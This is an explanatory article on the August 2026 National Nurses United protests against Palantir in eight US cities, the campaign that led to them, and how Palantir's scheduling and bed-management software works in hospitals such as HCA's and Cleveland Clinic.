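# The August 2026 nurses' protests against Palantir's software in US hospitals

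## What happened on August 27, 2026, and who was involved?

On Thursday, August 27, 2026, members of National Nurses United (NNU), the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, protested in eight cities against Palantir, a company whose software combines an organization's separate data sets and supports or automates decisions based on them. Nurses and their allies rallied and blocked traffic in Palo Alto, Los Angeles, Chicago, Washington, Portland (Maine), Asheville, Austin and New Orleans. They object to hospitals' use of Palantir's software, which they say leaves shifts short of nurses, and to the company's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests, detains and deports immigrants. They want hospitals, elected officials and public investors to cut ties with the company.

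In its advance notice, *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*, National Nurses United called the day its largest coordinated national action against Palantir so far. Smaller events preceded it, including a candlelight vigil in Palo Alto that National Nurses United (2026) advertised for February 5. Another smaller event followed in San Francisco on September 30, according to Gazetteer SF's *Nurses union takes to Market Street to demand ‘Palantir out!’* (2026).

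### The union, the company and the hospital chain

NNU has more than 225,000 members by its own count. Its affiliates include the California Nurses Association/National Nurses Organizing Committee and the nurses' associations of Michigan, Minnesota, New York State and Washington, DC. It deals with for-profit chains, regional hospital systems and very large integrated systems such as Kaiser in California. Some of those relationships were already tense. By May 2025, nurses at University Medical Center in New Orleans were on their third strike of a single contract negotiation, according to Axios' *May Day protests planned in New Orleans* (2025). In March 2026, the California affiliate said that more than 23,000 of its members at Kaiser would strike for a day in sympathy with mental health workers who objected to Kaiser's use of AI, according to KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join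 Strike Over Use Of AI*.

Palantir was founded in 2003 by a group that included the investors Peter Thiel and Joe Lonsdale. Its chief executive is Alex Karp. The company started in Palo Alto and moved its headquarters to Denver in 2020, according to Mountain View Voice's coverage of an earlier demonstration. Two of its products are relevant to hospitals. Foundry, a data platform, combines records that a hospital may keep in separate programs, such as shift rosters, payroll and bed records, and links the entries that concern the same nurse, bed or patient. AIP runs on top of Foundry and connects AI models to the linked data, so that a manager can ask a question in ordinary language or get a suggested action, such as a draft roster. Palantir sells to private companies in many industries and to governments, particularly military and immigration authorities. Its US government customers include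 the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security, which ICE belongs to.

HCA Healthcare (HCA) is the largest for-profit hospital operator in the country. It owns Mission Hospital in Asheville and runs the St. David's hospitals in Central Texas, so it is a major employer of nurses in or near two of the eight protest cities. HCA developed Timpani, its nurse scheduling and staffing tool, with Palantir. Scheduling assigns nurses to shifts weeks ahead, and staffing adjusts how many nurses a unit has on a given shift. The protesters also spoke about immigration and war, but most of what they said about hospital software was about Timpani.

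### What the nurses asked for

The union worded its demands a little differently for different audiences. On the sign-up page for supporters, National Nurses United's *Join union nurses’ Palantir Out Day of Action*, it called on "hospitals, elected officials, and our government" to cut ties with Palantir immediately. In Chicago it added pension funds. Put together, there were three demands:

- Hospitals should end their contracts with Palantir. The union's press releases single out HCA and MaineHealth, a hospital system in Maine, and its petition, National Nurses United's *Take action*, adds Cone Health, an affiliate of Kaiser.
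- Elected officials should cut the government's ties with the company.
- Public investors should sell their Palantir holdings. The specific target was the Cook County pension fund in Chicago, which by the union's figure had $28 million in the company.

The demand on elected officials is much less specific than the others. A hospital system can cancel a contract, and a pension board can vote to sell a holding. But in its two press releases about the day, the union named no bill that it wanted passed and no officeholder that it wanted to act, although it did criticize several federal contracts. Jamie Brown, the president of National Nurses United, tied this demand to a broader complaint that hospitals face large cuts under H.R. 1, the 2025 federal budget law, while Palantir collects government money. In *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’*, the union's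 press release on the protests, Brown wanted public resources to go to "working people, not billionaires and their corporations."

### The shoes, the notes and the umbrellas

The union planned the same street display for every city. Nurses set out 50 pairs of baby shoes on the road, each pair representing ten of the 500 babies that, by the union's count, federal agents had detained nationwide since President Trump's second term began. The display also included enlarged images of notes that detained children had written. The nurses carried large red umbrellas with eyes on them to show they were watching Palantir. Local reporters corroborated parts of the union's description, seeing the shoes in Austin and both the shoes and the umbrellas in Asheville.

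The numbers behind the shoes come from the union. Its press releases gave about 500 babies and more than 6,000 children, all in the custody of ICE or US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency, at some point in the second Trump term. Its sign-up pages, such as National Nurses United's *Join union nurses’ Palantir Out Day of Action in Chicago*, gave "more than 500 babies and 6,200 children," a small difference that could come from rounding. A bigger problem is that the releases set no age limit for a "baby" and leave it unclear whether the 500 are part of the 6,000. The allied union UE (the United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers) repeated the figures as fact in UE (2026), but this doesn't confirm them. The figures should stay attributed to the nurses' union unless they are checked against detention records.

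Even an accurate count would not show how much Palantir's software contributed to the children's detention. On the sign-up pages, the union wrote that Palantir's apps "have allowed ICE to imprison" these children, referring to ELITE, which ICE uses to locate people it may arrest. But the union's total also includes children in CBP custody, and border agents detain many families as they cross, when no one needs software to find an address. ICE may well have located some of the children's families through ELITE, but the total doesn't show how many. A reader who sees 50 pairs of shoes beside the word "Palantir" could easily attribute all the detentions to its software.

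### Chicago

The Chicago protesters met at noon outside the Cook County pension fund's building at 70 West Madison Street. The site reflected the union's demand that the fund, which invests nurses' retirement money, completely divest from Palantir. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago nurses plan downtown protest against Palantir*, which drew on information from the union, the station had asked Palantir for comment but had not yet received a reply.

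Harrison (2026), in *Nurses protest nationwide against Palantir, citing ICE surveillance and hospital automation*, reported that the crowd held up traffic on West Madison Street for about 15 minutes and chanted against ICE, war and Palantir. The article ran in *People's World*, a left-wing labor paper that openly sides with the protesters, but its reporter was there, so it is better evidence that the street was blocked than a press release would be.

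The main nurse in Harrison's account is Elizabeth, who has worked at Cook County Hospital for 15 years. She wanted the pension money to go into local communities instead of war, and she warned that executives were rushing to replace clinical judgment with "untested and unregulated technology." Her warning matches the union's press release almost word for word, so it shows what the union wanted its speakers to convey and should not count as separate testimony about software on a Chicago ward.

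Several other speakers came from outside nursing. Vicky Kurzydlo, recording secretary of the Chicago Teachers Union, objected to "data mining without people's permission" to track down immigrants. A pastor from Arise, a faith-based labor organization, spoke of a religious duty to oppose dehumanization in the United States and in Palestine. Husam Marajda of the Palestinian Community Network discussed another investor, the state's pension board, and invited the crowd to a demonstration there in September. Theo Clifford, president of the UE local for graduate workers at Northwestern University, criticized an agreement between the university and the federal government. Clifford said the agreement had tightened surveillance of the local's noncitizen members, who make up nearly a third of the workers it represents.

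### Austin

The Austin protest had the fullest exchange between the two sides, though the other side was not Palantir. The Austin public radio station KUT covered it in a story that KWBU ran as *Nurses in Austin join nationwide protest against AI firm Palantir's role* (2026). Dozens of people gathered near Riverside Drive and South Congress Avenue and marched down South Congress to the offices of 8VC, a venture capital firm (one that invests in young companies). Taylor Critendon, a union representative with NNU, led the chants. The marchers blocked lanes of the avenue, held up banners and baby shoes, and put "Palantir Out!" posters and stickers on the front of the building and a bandage-shaped sticker on the firm's sign.

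Monica Gonzalez, an NNU member who spoke at the protest, said the organizers chose 8VC, a venture capital firm, because its co-founder and managing partner, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded Palantir. She said HCA uses Timpani for patient assignments and staffing, and that "sometimes they short-staff them," meaning the nurses. She thought people should make those decisions, not "an artificial intelligence machine."

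In a speech, US Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Austin, urged the crowd to keep protesting against AI's encroachment on health care and society. "We have to block this ridiculous AI oligarchy from Palantir," he said, for the sake of the babies and of people's current and future jobs. He said the country already has mass inequality, and that AI billionaires want to "put that oligarchy on steroids" so that a few of them can become trillionaires while everyone else loses.

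After the speeches, Jake Medwell, another co-founder of 8VC, came out of the office and said, "If you're going to protest, you should do your research, right?" He said the firm "has nothing to do with Palantir," except that one of the partners "happened to start it years ago."

Gonzalez said the union chose 8VC because Lonsdale helped found Palantir. Medwell confirmed Lonsdale's role, but the two sides disagreed about whether it mattered. Medwell has a point, because 8VC is not a hospital, a public office or a public pension fund. None of the union's three demands was addressed to the firm, and nobody there could have granted one. The choice makes more sense as a way to get attention. Lonsdale is a prominent Palantir founder with an office on a main street in Austin, and the march drew a member of Congress and a radio crew. An HCA hospital would have fitted Gonzalez's complaint about staffing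 much better.

The state labor federation also helped in Texas by putting the protest on its calendar. Texas AFL-CIO's *Austin* (2026) lists it for noon to 1:30 p.m.

### Asheville

The hospital complaint was most closely tied to a local employer in Asheville, since HCA owns Mission Hospital and NNU has a chapter there. The local outlet 828newsNOW had announced a noon gathering at Pack Square Park, in the city center. Daniel Walton of the *Asheville Citizen Times* reported that two men in fluorescent safety vests laid out the baby shoes on Broadway Street while protesters with red umbrellas stood in the road and stopped traffic for several minutes. Cardinal & Pine also carried his report, as *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC’s Mission Hospital* (2026).

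Rebecca Speas, a registered nurse in Mission's cardiac unit, told the crowd that she and her colleagues were distressed by Palantir's work for ICE and the armed forces, and that the shoes stood for "the hundreds of babies that have been kidnapped by ICE." She also criticized Timpani, which a Mission spokesperson says the hospital does not use.

Jeffrey Burroughs, who was running for Asheville City Council, was the only candidate or elected official to attend. He linked the protest to a recent local outcry over Flock Safety, which sells surveillance technology, and to the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. These concerns are separate from short staffing and suggest that some of the support in Asheville came from people who were already uneasy about surveillance.

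In an editor's note on Walton's story, the newspaper discloses that its parent company, USA Today Co., has partnered with Palantir to automate the creation of shopping links in its articles. The partnership does not seem to have softened the report. Walton described the nurses' criticisms at length and asked the hospital about them.

### Palo Alto and Washington

Cathy Kennedy, a president of both NNU and its California affiliate, described the Palo Alto protest in an interview with the broadcaster Sonali Kolhatkar, who published it as *Why Are Nurses Protesting AI Surveillance Company Palantir*. Kennedy said two buses came from Sacramento and met nurses from Oakland and San Francisco, along with community allies. They carried "Purge Palantir" signs and huge mock Band-Aids with slogans on them. She said they chose Palo Alto because it "is where the headquarters of Palantir is." Palantir began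 in the city but had moved its headquarters away six years earlier. Kennedy was at the protest, but she is also a union leader, so her account and the press release both come from the union's side.

In Washington, National Nurses United asked people to meet at 950 Wisconsin Avenue NW and then rally at the corner of M and Thomas Jefferson streets, both in Georgetown. The union's invitation, *Join union nurses’ Palantir Out Day of Action in Washington D.C*, gave no reason for the location. WAMU's *D.C. area nurses join nationwide protests over sharing of health data* (2026) confirms that the protest happened. The public radio station's summary emphasized the nurses' argument that Palantir's technology was helping ICE track down immigrants through records from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

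At the Washington rally, April Ma, a member of a UE local, praised nurses as the workers "who make this health care system run" and condemned spending on incarceration and surveillance at patients' expense. A photograph in UE's report shows members of the same local at the protest with Carl Rosen, the union's retired president.

### Portland, Los Angeles and New Orleans

KUT and *People's World* both listed these three cities among the protest locations, but the only account of what happened there comes from the union's press release. NNU said in it that nurses stopped traffic and laid out the shoes in all eight places, but gave no site, speaker or crowd size for any of these three.

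The Portland protest, at least, had an obvious local reason. A month earlier, National Nurses United had called a rally there to demand that MaineHealth cancel its Palantir contract (*MaineHealth management refuses to cut ties with Palantir*). The hospital system replied that it uses a Palantir product on behalf of patients whose insurers deny coverage (MaineHealth, 2026). Kelli Brennan, a Portland nurse, later discussed the campaign on a labor podcast with colleagues from Chicago and Kansas City (Alvarez, 2026, *'Purge Palantir!'*).

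The union did not explain why it chose Los Angeles and New Orleans, and in its material for the day it named no hospital in either city as a Palantir customer. It probably chose them because it is strong there. It could call on nurses in both cities, and those in New Orleans had recently picketed.

### How many people came

NNU said "hundreds of registered nurses" took part nationwide, joined by patients and allies. KUT reported "dozens" of protesters in Austin, including those who weren't nurses. The two figures are consistent, since eight crowds of 50 would total 400 people. But if Austin was typical, and if allied groups made up a fair part of each crowd as they did in Chicago and Asheville, the number of nurses was more likely in the low hundreds than the high hundreds. The Palo Alto protest may have been larger than Austin's, because two full buses would bring about a hundred people,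 not counting anyone from the Bay Area.

Either way, the protesters were a small part of the union. Even 900 nurses would be four in every thousand members. The low turnout is a poor guide to what other members think, because the protests were held around midday on a working Thursday, when many nurses would have been on shift. The protests are evidence of what the union's leaders and most active members want, and of their ability to hold the same event in eight places at once, but they are weak evidence of what nurses in general think.

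The disruption was also modest. The union called it "civil disobedience." Reporters gave its duration in only two cities, several minutes in Asheville and about 15 minutes in Chicago. Neither KUT nor the *Citizen Times* reported any arrests.

### The allies

Five national organizations supplied statements for the union's press release: the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organization; the antiwar group CodePink; Mijente, a Latino organizing group; Jewish Voice for Peace; and the U.S. Campaign for Palestinian Rights. Local partners in Asheville included Jewish Voice for Peace, the Western North Carolina Central Labor Council, Just Economics, the Center for Progressive Reform, North Carolina's A. Philip Randolph Institute, Patients Union and the Southern Workers Assembly. UE sent speakers to Washington and Chicago.

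Most of these groups had come to oppose Palantir over immigration enforcement or the war in Gaza, and hospitals were secondary in their statements. Olivia DiNucci of CodePink described Palantir as "a common enemy" that brings movements together, and listed among their causes Medicare for All (a proposal for universal public health insurance), an end to "the genocide in Gaza" and an end to mass deportations. Dani Noble of Jewish Voice for Peace argued that Palantir had no place in hospitals because of its work for the police and the military. The U.S. Campaign for Palestinian Rights came closest to the nurses' own complaint when it said that Palantir's technology puts patient care "in the hands of a machine."

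The coalition made the crowds larger and the message broader. This has some advantages for a hospital, because an administrator can answer only the question about software and leave the rest to Palantir. When Walton asked Mission for a response, spokesperson Nancy Lindell said that nurses had helped create the scheduling tool and that it "does not independently make scheduling decisions or use patient data." The published reply contains nothing about ICE or Gaza. Palantir had not answered Fox 32 when the station published its preview.

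## How did the campaign grow, and was this the union's largest action?

NNU's campaign against Palantir began with a vigil in one California city in February 2026 and reached eight cities by late August. The union's claim that the August protests were its largest coordinated actions against the company seems right. But its strikes against hospital employers have involved far more nurses, and in February it protested against ICE in more places on a single day.

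### Hospital AI came first

NNU objected to AI in hospitals well before it objected to Palantir. In 2023, its executive director said in a statement to the US Senate that AI was limiting nurses' professional judgment and putting patients at risk. In April 2024, hundreds of union nurses demonstrated outside Kaiser Permanente in San Francisco, the same week Kaiser was hosting a conference due to cover AI, according to 404 Media's *Nurses Protest 'Deeply Troubling' Use of AI in Hospitals*.

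That protest was largely about clinical software such as Kaiser's Advance Alert system, which analyzes patients' data every hour. The union argued that such monitoring tools give nurses excessive or faulty alerts and miss things a nurse would notice at the bedside, such as the smell of a patient's breath. Kaiser replied that its AI tools don't make medical decisions. It had estimated that Advance Alert saves 500 lives a year.

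The nurses said they weren't against new technology. They wanted unions to take part in every step of its development and to decide whether and how hospitals use it. The much simpler demand two years later was that hospitals drop Palantir as a supplier, whatever its software did for them.

Other groups were already protesting against Palantir. Purge Palantir is a coalition of unions, immigrant rights groups and community organizations. Two of its organizers told Constanze Kurz and Timur Vorkul, in *Palantir is really toxic*, that it grew out of No Tech for ICE, a campaign from President Trump's first term that also targeted Google and Amazon. The broadcaster Democracy Now! reported that protesters across the country held a "Purge Palantir" day of action in July 2025, and that New York police arrested at least four people after demonstrators blocked the entrance to the company's Manhattan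 offices. A month later Our Revolution (2025), a progressive political group, announced protests in ten cities, though it had not yet chosen a site in seven of them.

National Nurses United's big 2025 march had a broader theme. In *Nurses from around the globe take part* (2025), the union announced that nurses from the United States and 28 other countries would march through San Francisco on October 8 under the slogan "Democracy Is Not for Sale," against what it called the billionaire agenda.

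### The killing of Alex Pretti

In January 2026, federal agents killed Alex Pretti, a registered nurse, while he was observing immigration officers in Minneapolis. NNU says its members held dozens of vigils for him around the country. The next one was planned for February 5 in a park near Palantir's Palo Alto campus.

*Nurses, community allies to highlight connection between ICE violence and Palantir*, National Nurses United's announcement of that vigil, was apparently the union's first statement to combine Pretti's death, Palantir's work for ICE and the Timpani scheduling tool in one argument. Its main speaker, Blaine Walke, worked as an endoscopy nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital in San Jose, which HCA owns. Walke said Pretti's death had shaken nurses because he was killed for showing "nursing values of care and compassion," and that Palantir had "blood on their hands."

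NNU argued that Palantir shares the blame for what happens during ICE's operations because it helps ICE operate. The union offered no evidence in the announcement that Palantir's software had played a direct part in Pretti's death. He was watching the agents, and nothing suggests that they had used an app to find him.

The death looks like a turning point for the nurses, mainly because of the timing. Within about two weeks, a union that had been fighting hospital AI for years held a vigil near the offices of an ICE contractor. The Purge Palantir organizers also told Kurz and Vorkul that the deaths in Minnesota had led people to press their representatives about money from the company. But the wider campaign was already getting results. In December 2025, a month before Pretti died, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois gave away $29,300 he had received from Palantir's leadership,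 according to a list of results kept by the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), the Quaker group in the coalition. Nurses in Minnesota were also worried about immigration enforcement before the killing. National Nurse (2026), the union's magazine, begins its account of them in January 2025, when the new administration opened hospitals, schools and places of worship to enforcement.

On February 19, the union protested against ICE in eight states. Its members demanded that Congress stop funding ICE and CBP, Aere (2026) reported for the public broadcaster KPBS in *Anti-ICE protests staged by nurses' union at San Diego County hospitals*. The union's announcement, which Amigos805 published locally as *Union registered nurses across the country*, also called for ICE to be abolished.

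### Politicians' donations

After the Palo Alto vigil, the nurses first targeted politicians. In January 2026 Purge Palantir had launched a tracker called the Palantir Payroll, which lists members of Congress who have received money from the company's executives or its political action committee. Nurses in any state could look up their representatives and hold a press conference outside the office of anyone listed.

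The campaign won early support from Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley. He appeared with the coalition at a Kaiser site in Santa Clara on February 21 and gave $49,000 to community groups. According to National Nurses United's *Registered nurses applaud Rep. Ro Khanna donating $49K in Palantir contributions* (2026), this was all the money he had ever received from Palantir executives.

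On March 12, nurses and their allies went to the Portland office of Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. By the tracker's count, Collins had received more than $105,000 from Palantir executives, making her one of the top three recipients in Congress. In *Nurses, constituents demand Collins return donations from Palantir, ICE's top tech contractor*, National Nurses United asked her to refuse further donations and to give the same amount to immigrant rights and community organizations.

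The union then reused the format. National Nurses United's *Nurses, constituents demand Rep. Jacobs return donations from Palantir* announced a protest on March 26 at the San Diego office of Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who had received about $3,500 from one Palantir executive. On July 15, nurses protested at the Chicago home of Senator Dick Durbin, another Democrat, over more than $14,000 in donations, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses, constituents demand Sen. Durbin return donations from Palantir*. Both releases repeated a sentence from the Maine release about health coverage for "tens of thousands of Mainers." This careless mistake shows how little work it took to repeat the protest in a new city.

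Of these three, only Jacobs appears on AFSC's list, which runs to November 2026, of politicians who gave up Palantir money. In September, six months after the protest, she told AFSC that she had redirected hers to a local workers' rights group. Sums like $3,500 matter little to either the politician or the company, so giving them up was an easy concession. The campaign still gained some public promises from members of Congress, which it could cite when it pressed other members.

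### HCA and MaineHealth

The nurses turned their attention to hospital executives in the spring. HCA's founding family, the Frists, gave their name to a Nashville art museum that holds an annual gala, and nurses had protested outside it for years over cuts to staffing and services. National Nurses United made Palantir the theme of the April 18 protest. In *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026), the union said nurses would hand guests flyers about HCA's business with the company. Valerie Jean, a nurse at an HCA hospital in Florida, accused the chain of using AI "to justify further staffing cuts" and said the answer to short staffing was to hire more nurses.

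Portland had the most sustained local campaign. The union's affiliate there, the Maine State Nurses Association, held a press conference on May 1 to demand that MaineHealth cancel its contract. The association also announced a petition to the hospital system, which it wrote with AFSC and Purge Palantir (National Nurses United, *Registered nurses, allies to demand Maine Health cancel contract with Palantir Technologies*). Troy Jackson, a candidate for governor whom the nurses had endorsed, joined them at the press conference. Andrew Gesler, a nurse at Maine Medical Center, said there that MaineHealth had given too little information about the contract and that he worried about patients' personal data, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026).

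A protest in St. Louis followed on June 3. In July, immigration agents shot and killed two men within days of each other, Lorenzo Salgado Araujo in Texas and Johan Sebastián Durán Guerrero in Biddeford, Maine. Durán Guerrero died on July 13. According to the union, MaineHealth's letter refusing to end the contract was dated the same day.

The nurses rallied again in Portland on July 23, according to O'Brien's *Tell MaineHealth to End Its Contract with Palantir*, written for the state's labor federation. Before the rally, Meg Sinclair, one of the nurses, said there was no reason to think that another company "couldn't provide the same services Palantir does." National Nurses United had described the MaineHealth product as a tool for automating communications with insurers, and Sinclair objected to the company that made it. A different supplier might have satisfied her but would not have satisfied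 the Kaiser protesters of 2024, who objected to what software does to nursing.

The dispute in Maine became even more personal when ICE detained Debora Kapisha, a union member who worked at Maine Medical Center, at Portland's airport. ICE had released her by August 6, according to National Nurses United's *Maine press releases*. Three weeks later, Portland was one of the eight cities where nurses protested.

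### September and after

On September 28 the union began what it called a global week of action to push public institutions, including hospitals, to end their contracts with Palantir and sell their shares in it. NNU coordinated the week with health workers in Britain, where Palantir has a large contract with the National Health Service, according to *Nurses Across US Demand Hospitals Cut Ties With Palantir* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). A Purge Palantir organizer told Kurz and Vorkul that the British health workers' campaign was "bigger and stronger than what we have in the U.S."

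The best-documented American event of the week was a march in San Francisco on Wednesday, September 30. At about 2 p.m., the marchers left the downtown hotel where the California Nurses Association/National Nurses Organizing Committee was holding its annual convention. Police escorted them as they followed a truck with the sign "Palantir tracks, ICE attacks!" to ICE's offices on Sansome Street.

Gazetteer SF wrote that "hundreds" of nurses, administrators and union organizers took part. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, the president of the California union, estimated 1,500, or nearly everyone at the convention. "Hundreds" could include 1,500, but a reporter who thought she was looking at that many people would probably have written "more than a thousand." Gutierrez Vo also seems to have assumed that almost nobody stayed behind at the hotel. The true number was probably between several hundred and 1,500.

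Even the higher figure would be weak evidence that the campaign had grown since August. The marchers were active union members already in the city for another reason, and the same union had marched through San Francisco the previous October. The theme had changed from billionaires in general to one company.

The union also had concerns besides Palantir that autumn. Between the August protests and the global week, the union organized strikes and pickets against Prime Healthcare, a hospital chain that had suspended nurses in Illinois, and announced a joint protest by Kaiser and Sutter Health nurses in Oakland. The campaign's biggest news in the following months came from Britain, where the government announced in November 2026 that the health service's Palantir contract would end in 2029, according to AFSC.

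### Was August 27 the largest?

In its notice of August 24, National Nurses United called the coming protests the "largest coordinated, national actions" that its nurses and their allies had organized "to date against Palantir." The claim covers only actions against Palantir, not everything the union has organized, and Fox 32 Chicago kept that limit when it repeated the claim. The union made the claim three days before the protests, so it must have meant the number of cities rather than the size of the crowds.

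On that basis, the claim holds for NNU's own protests. Before August 27, the union had announced or held at least nine events against Palantir in 2026, three of them in Portland, each in a single city on its own date. Protests in any two cities on the same day would therefore have set a record.

The claim is a little harder to assess because it includes the nurses' "allies." Purge Palantir had already held its national day of action in July 2025, and if that counts as the work of allies, the August 27 action might not have been the largest. If Our Revolution's ten events went ahead as planned, the nurses' action was also not the most widespread protest against Palantir overall.

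The table compares the August 27 action with other 2026 actions by NNU and its affiliates, including a New York strike that Peltz (2026) described as the city's largest nursing strike in decades and a New Orleans strike covered in People's World's *New Orleans nurses end strike over short-staffing and bargaining issues*. The claim does not mean, for instance, that August 27 was NNU's largest action against any single company.

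| Date in 2026 | Action | Places | Nurses | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | Protests against ICE and CBP | Eight states | Not given | Aere |
| Until late February | Strike at NewYork-Presbyterian | One hospital system | More than 4,000 | Peltz |
| March | One-day sympathy strike at Kaiser | Not given | More than 23,000 called out | KFF Health News |
| May 1 to 6 | Strike at University Medical Center | One hospital in New Orleans | More than 600 | People's World |
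| August 27 | Protests against Palantir | Eight cities | "Hundreds" | National Nurses United |
| September 15 | Strikes and pickets against Prime Healthcare | Five hospitals in four states | Not given | National Nurses United |
| September 30 | March against Palantir | One city | "Hundreds," or 1,500 with others | Gazetteer SF |

The Kaiser strike was larger than the August protests against Palantir, which drew "hundreds" of people. The union expected 23,000 nurses to strike, and although the real turnout may have been lower, even one in twenty of them would have been 1,150 people. The strike was also about AI, so the August 27 protests weren't the union's largest action over hospital technology either. National Nurses United's *Nurses from Kaiser and Sutter systems plan joint protest in Oakland* (2026) gives a higher figure, 35,000, but that is the number of nurses covered by the contract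 talks, not the turnout at the protest.

The February 19 protests are a better comparison for August 27 than strikes are, because they were also a single day of coordinated political action. Nurses vote to strike over their own pay and conditions, while a midday street protest depends on volunteers. The February protests took place in eight states, with three in San Diego County, so there must have been at least ten. The August protests took place in six states and Washington, DC. August 27 was therefore smaller than NNU's protests six months earlier, at least by the number of sites.

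### How the union could protest in eight cities at once

NNU already had members across the country and recent experience organizing them. Its affiliate, the National Nurses Organizing Committee, represents more than 10,000 nurses at 19 HCA hospitals in seven states. HCA is a Palantir customer, and some of these nurses spoke for the campaign, including Walke in California, Jean in Florida and Rebecca Speas in Asheville. But they make up only about one in twenty of the union's members, and the union's presence at HCA doesn't explain why nurses protested in Portland, where the dispute was with MaineHealth, or in Chicago, where it was with a pension fund.

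The nature of Palantir's business probably mattered more. The Purge Palantir organizers pointed out that the company sells to businesses and governments, which makes a consumer boycott difficult. The campaign has to pressure the company's customers, its investors and the politicians who take its executives' money, and almost any large city has at least one of these. AFSC publishes a map of them and of Palantir's offices, so a local group can find a target without doing its own research. In a dispute with a hospital chain, by contrast, the obvious places to protest are the chain's own hospitals.

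Earlier protesters had also identified some of the sites. Our Revolution's 2025 plan listed 1025 Thomas Jefferson Street in Washington. The nurses rallied on the same street a year later, so both groups may have been targeting the same Palantir office.

The coalition then supplied people and materials, and groups could take part without having a view on nurse scheduling. Maine People's Action joined the protest at Collins's office, and a tenants' and community group joined the one in San Diego. A member of the Chicago Teachers Union spoke outside Durbin's home, and another spoke at the pension fund six weeks later.

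At the San Francisco march, several nurses told Gazetteer SF that they feared Palantir would pass patients' data to immigration authorities. Many said they didn't know whether their own hospital used Palantir's software, but they expected that most hospitals soon would.

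## What does Palantir's software do in hospitals, and how many use it?

Nurses can easily work with Palantir's software without knowing it, because it usually goes by another name and does different jobs in different hospitals. Cleveland Clinic calls its version the Virtual Command Center, Tampa General Hospital has a set of applications called Hospital Sync, and HCA's version is called Timpani. Palantir's *AI for Hospitals* (2025), a slide deck for a University of Texas symposium, lists capacity management, staffing and scheduling, billing, clinical research and data analysis among the uses, though a hospital may have only one of these.

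Capacity management is the broadest of them. Much of it is bed management, which means deciding which patient goes to which bed and when, including transfers and discharges.

### From hospital records to a recommended bed

A hospital has most of the information it needs to assign beds, but keeps it in separate programs. The patient record contains diagnoses and doctors' orders. Other programs show which rooms are clean, which nurses are working and which patients will come out of surgery that afternoon. At Cleveland Clinic, managers used to piece this together through phone calls and meetings, and the operating rooms relied on Excel files, sticky notes and emails, according to the clinic's *How AI Assists With Staffing, Scheduling and Once-Tedious Tasks*.

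Palantir's software takes over much of this work in four steps:

1. It joins the data from these programs, so that a discharge order for the patient in room 412, for example, appears beside the cleaning status of room 412 and the number of nurses on that ward.
2. It forecasts how many patients will arrive, leave or move between wards.
3. It recommends an action, such as a bed for a new patient, a transfer to another hospital or a discharge to look at first.
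4. A member of staff accepts the recommendation or overrides it, and the result goes back into the data.

The forecast helps managers spot a bed shortage early enough to act. Suppose a ward has 30 beds and 28 are full. Five patients each have an 80% chance of going home today, which makes four expected discharges. If the forecast also includes seven new patients, the ward will be one bed short (2 + 4 − 7 = −1). A manager who sees this at 8 a.m. can ask a doctor to review someone who seems ready to leave, or send one of the new patients elsewhere. If nobody notices until late afternoon, a patient waits in the emergency department.

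Other companies sell similar systems. *The CARE Framework* (2026), a paper on AI command centers in general, describes the same core work of forecasting bed capacity, speeding up discharges and relieving emergency departments. Palantir promotes its software partly on speed and cost, saying in the description of an online talk that setup at one hospital typically takes less than a month and that manual methods "increase nursing labor costs."

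Supporters and opponents disagree about the fourth step. Palantir (2023) and Cleveland Clinic announced their system as software that gives managers forecasts and recommendations. *Palantir in Healthcare* (2026), a factsheet by Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee, which want hospitals to drop the company, lists "AI deciding which beds patients are placed in." Elsewhere it describes the AI tools as "recommending" transfers, which is closer to the hospitals' own description.

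Still, the software's recommendations can become decisions in practice if staff accept nearly all of them without much thought, as a bed manager with 40 patients waiting might. The best check would be how often staff reject recommendations (the override rate) and what happened to the patients afterward. Neither Cleveland Clinic's article nor Tampa General's press releases about Palantir include an override rate.

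### One patient, from the emergency department to a ward

This example follows an invented patient, Ruth, and combines software features that hospitals and Palantir describe. Ruth is 74 and arrives at the emergency department at 1 p.m. with a chest infection and an irregular heartbeat.

A nurse examines Ruth and decides, without the software, how urgently she needs a doctor. Once the nurse enters the notes, the software combines Ruth's data with everyone else's and includes her in the afternoon's forecast as a probable admission. Nobody has to act on this forecast.

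At 3 p.m. a doctor decides to admit Ruth and orders heart monitoring. The software compares her needs with the available beds and finds three possibilities. The cardiac unit has an empty bed, but a surgical patient is due to take it at 4. A medical ward has a bed with a monitor, and the patient in it will probably go home at 4:30. An isolation room is also empty, but the hospital keeps it for infectious patients. The software recommends the medical ward.

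Before deciding, the bed manager phones the ward's charge nurse, who runs the shift, and learns that two patients there have just become much sicker and that a nurse has gone home ill. The roster data don't yet include the nurse's absence. The manager overrides the recommendation and gives Ruth the cardiac bed, so the surgical patient has to wait in the recovery area. On the medical ward, a doctor still has to decide whether the other patient can go home, whatever the software predicted.

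The recommendation was reasonable given the data, but the data were out of date. A good system would let the manager quickly override the recommendation and record why, while a bad system, or an impatient boss even with a good system, would make her justify every override.

### Cleveland Clinic

Cleveland Clinic, a nonprofit hospital system based in Ohio, signed a 10-year agreement with Palantir for an undisclosed price, according to Healthcare Dive. The clinic also advised Palantir on the design of the Virtual Command Center, so it has a stake in the product's reputation as well as experience using it.

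The system had three active parts when the clinic described it in an article that Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic turns to tech to transform operations* dates to February 15, apparently in 2024:

- Hospital 360 shows how many patients are in the hospital now and forecasts how many beds will be free. It also tracks transfers and how long they take to get a bed.
- Staffing Matrix sets the expected number of patients against the nurses available. Managers can see who is on the roster for the shift, week or month, who has called off and who is on loan from another unit.
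- OR Stewardship shows how surgeons use the operating rooms and where there are openings. It also estimates how much space the recovery area will have and suggests changes.

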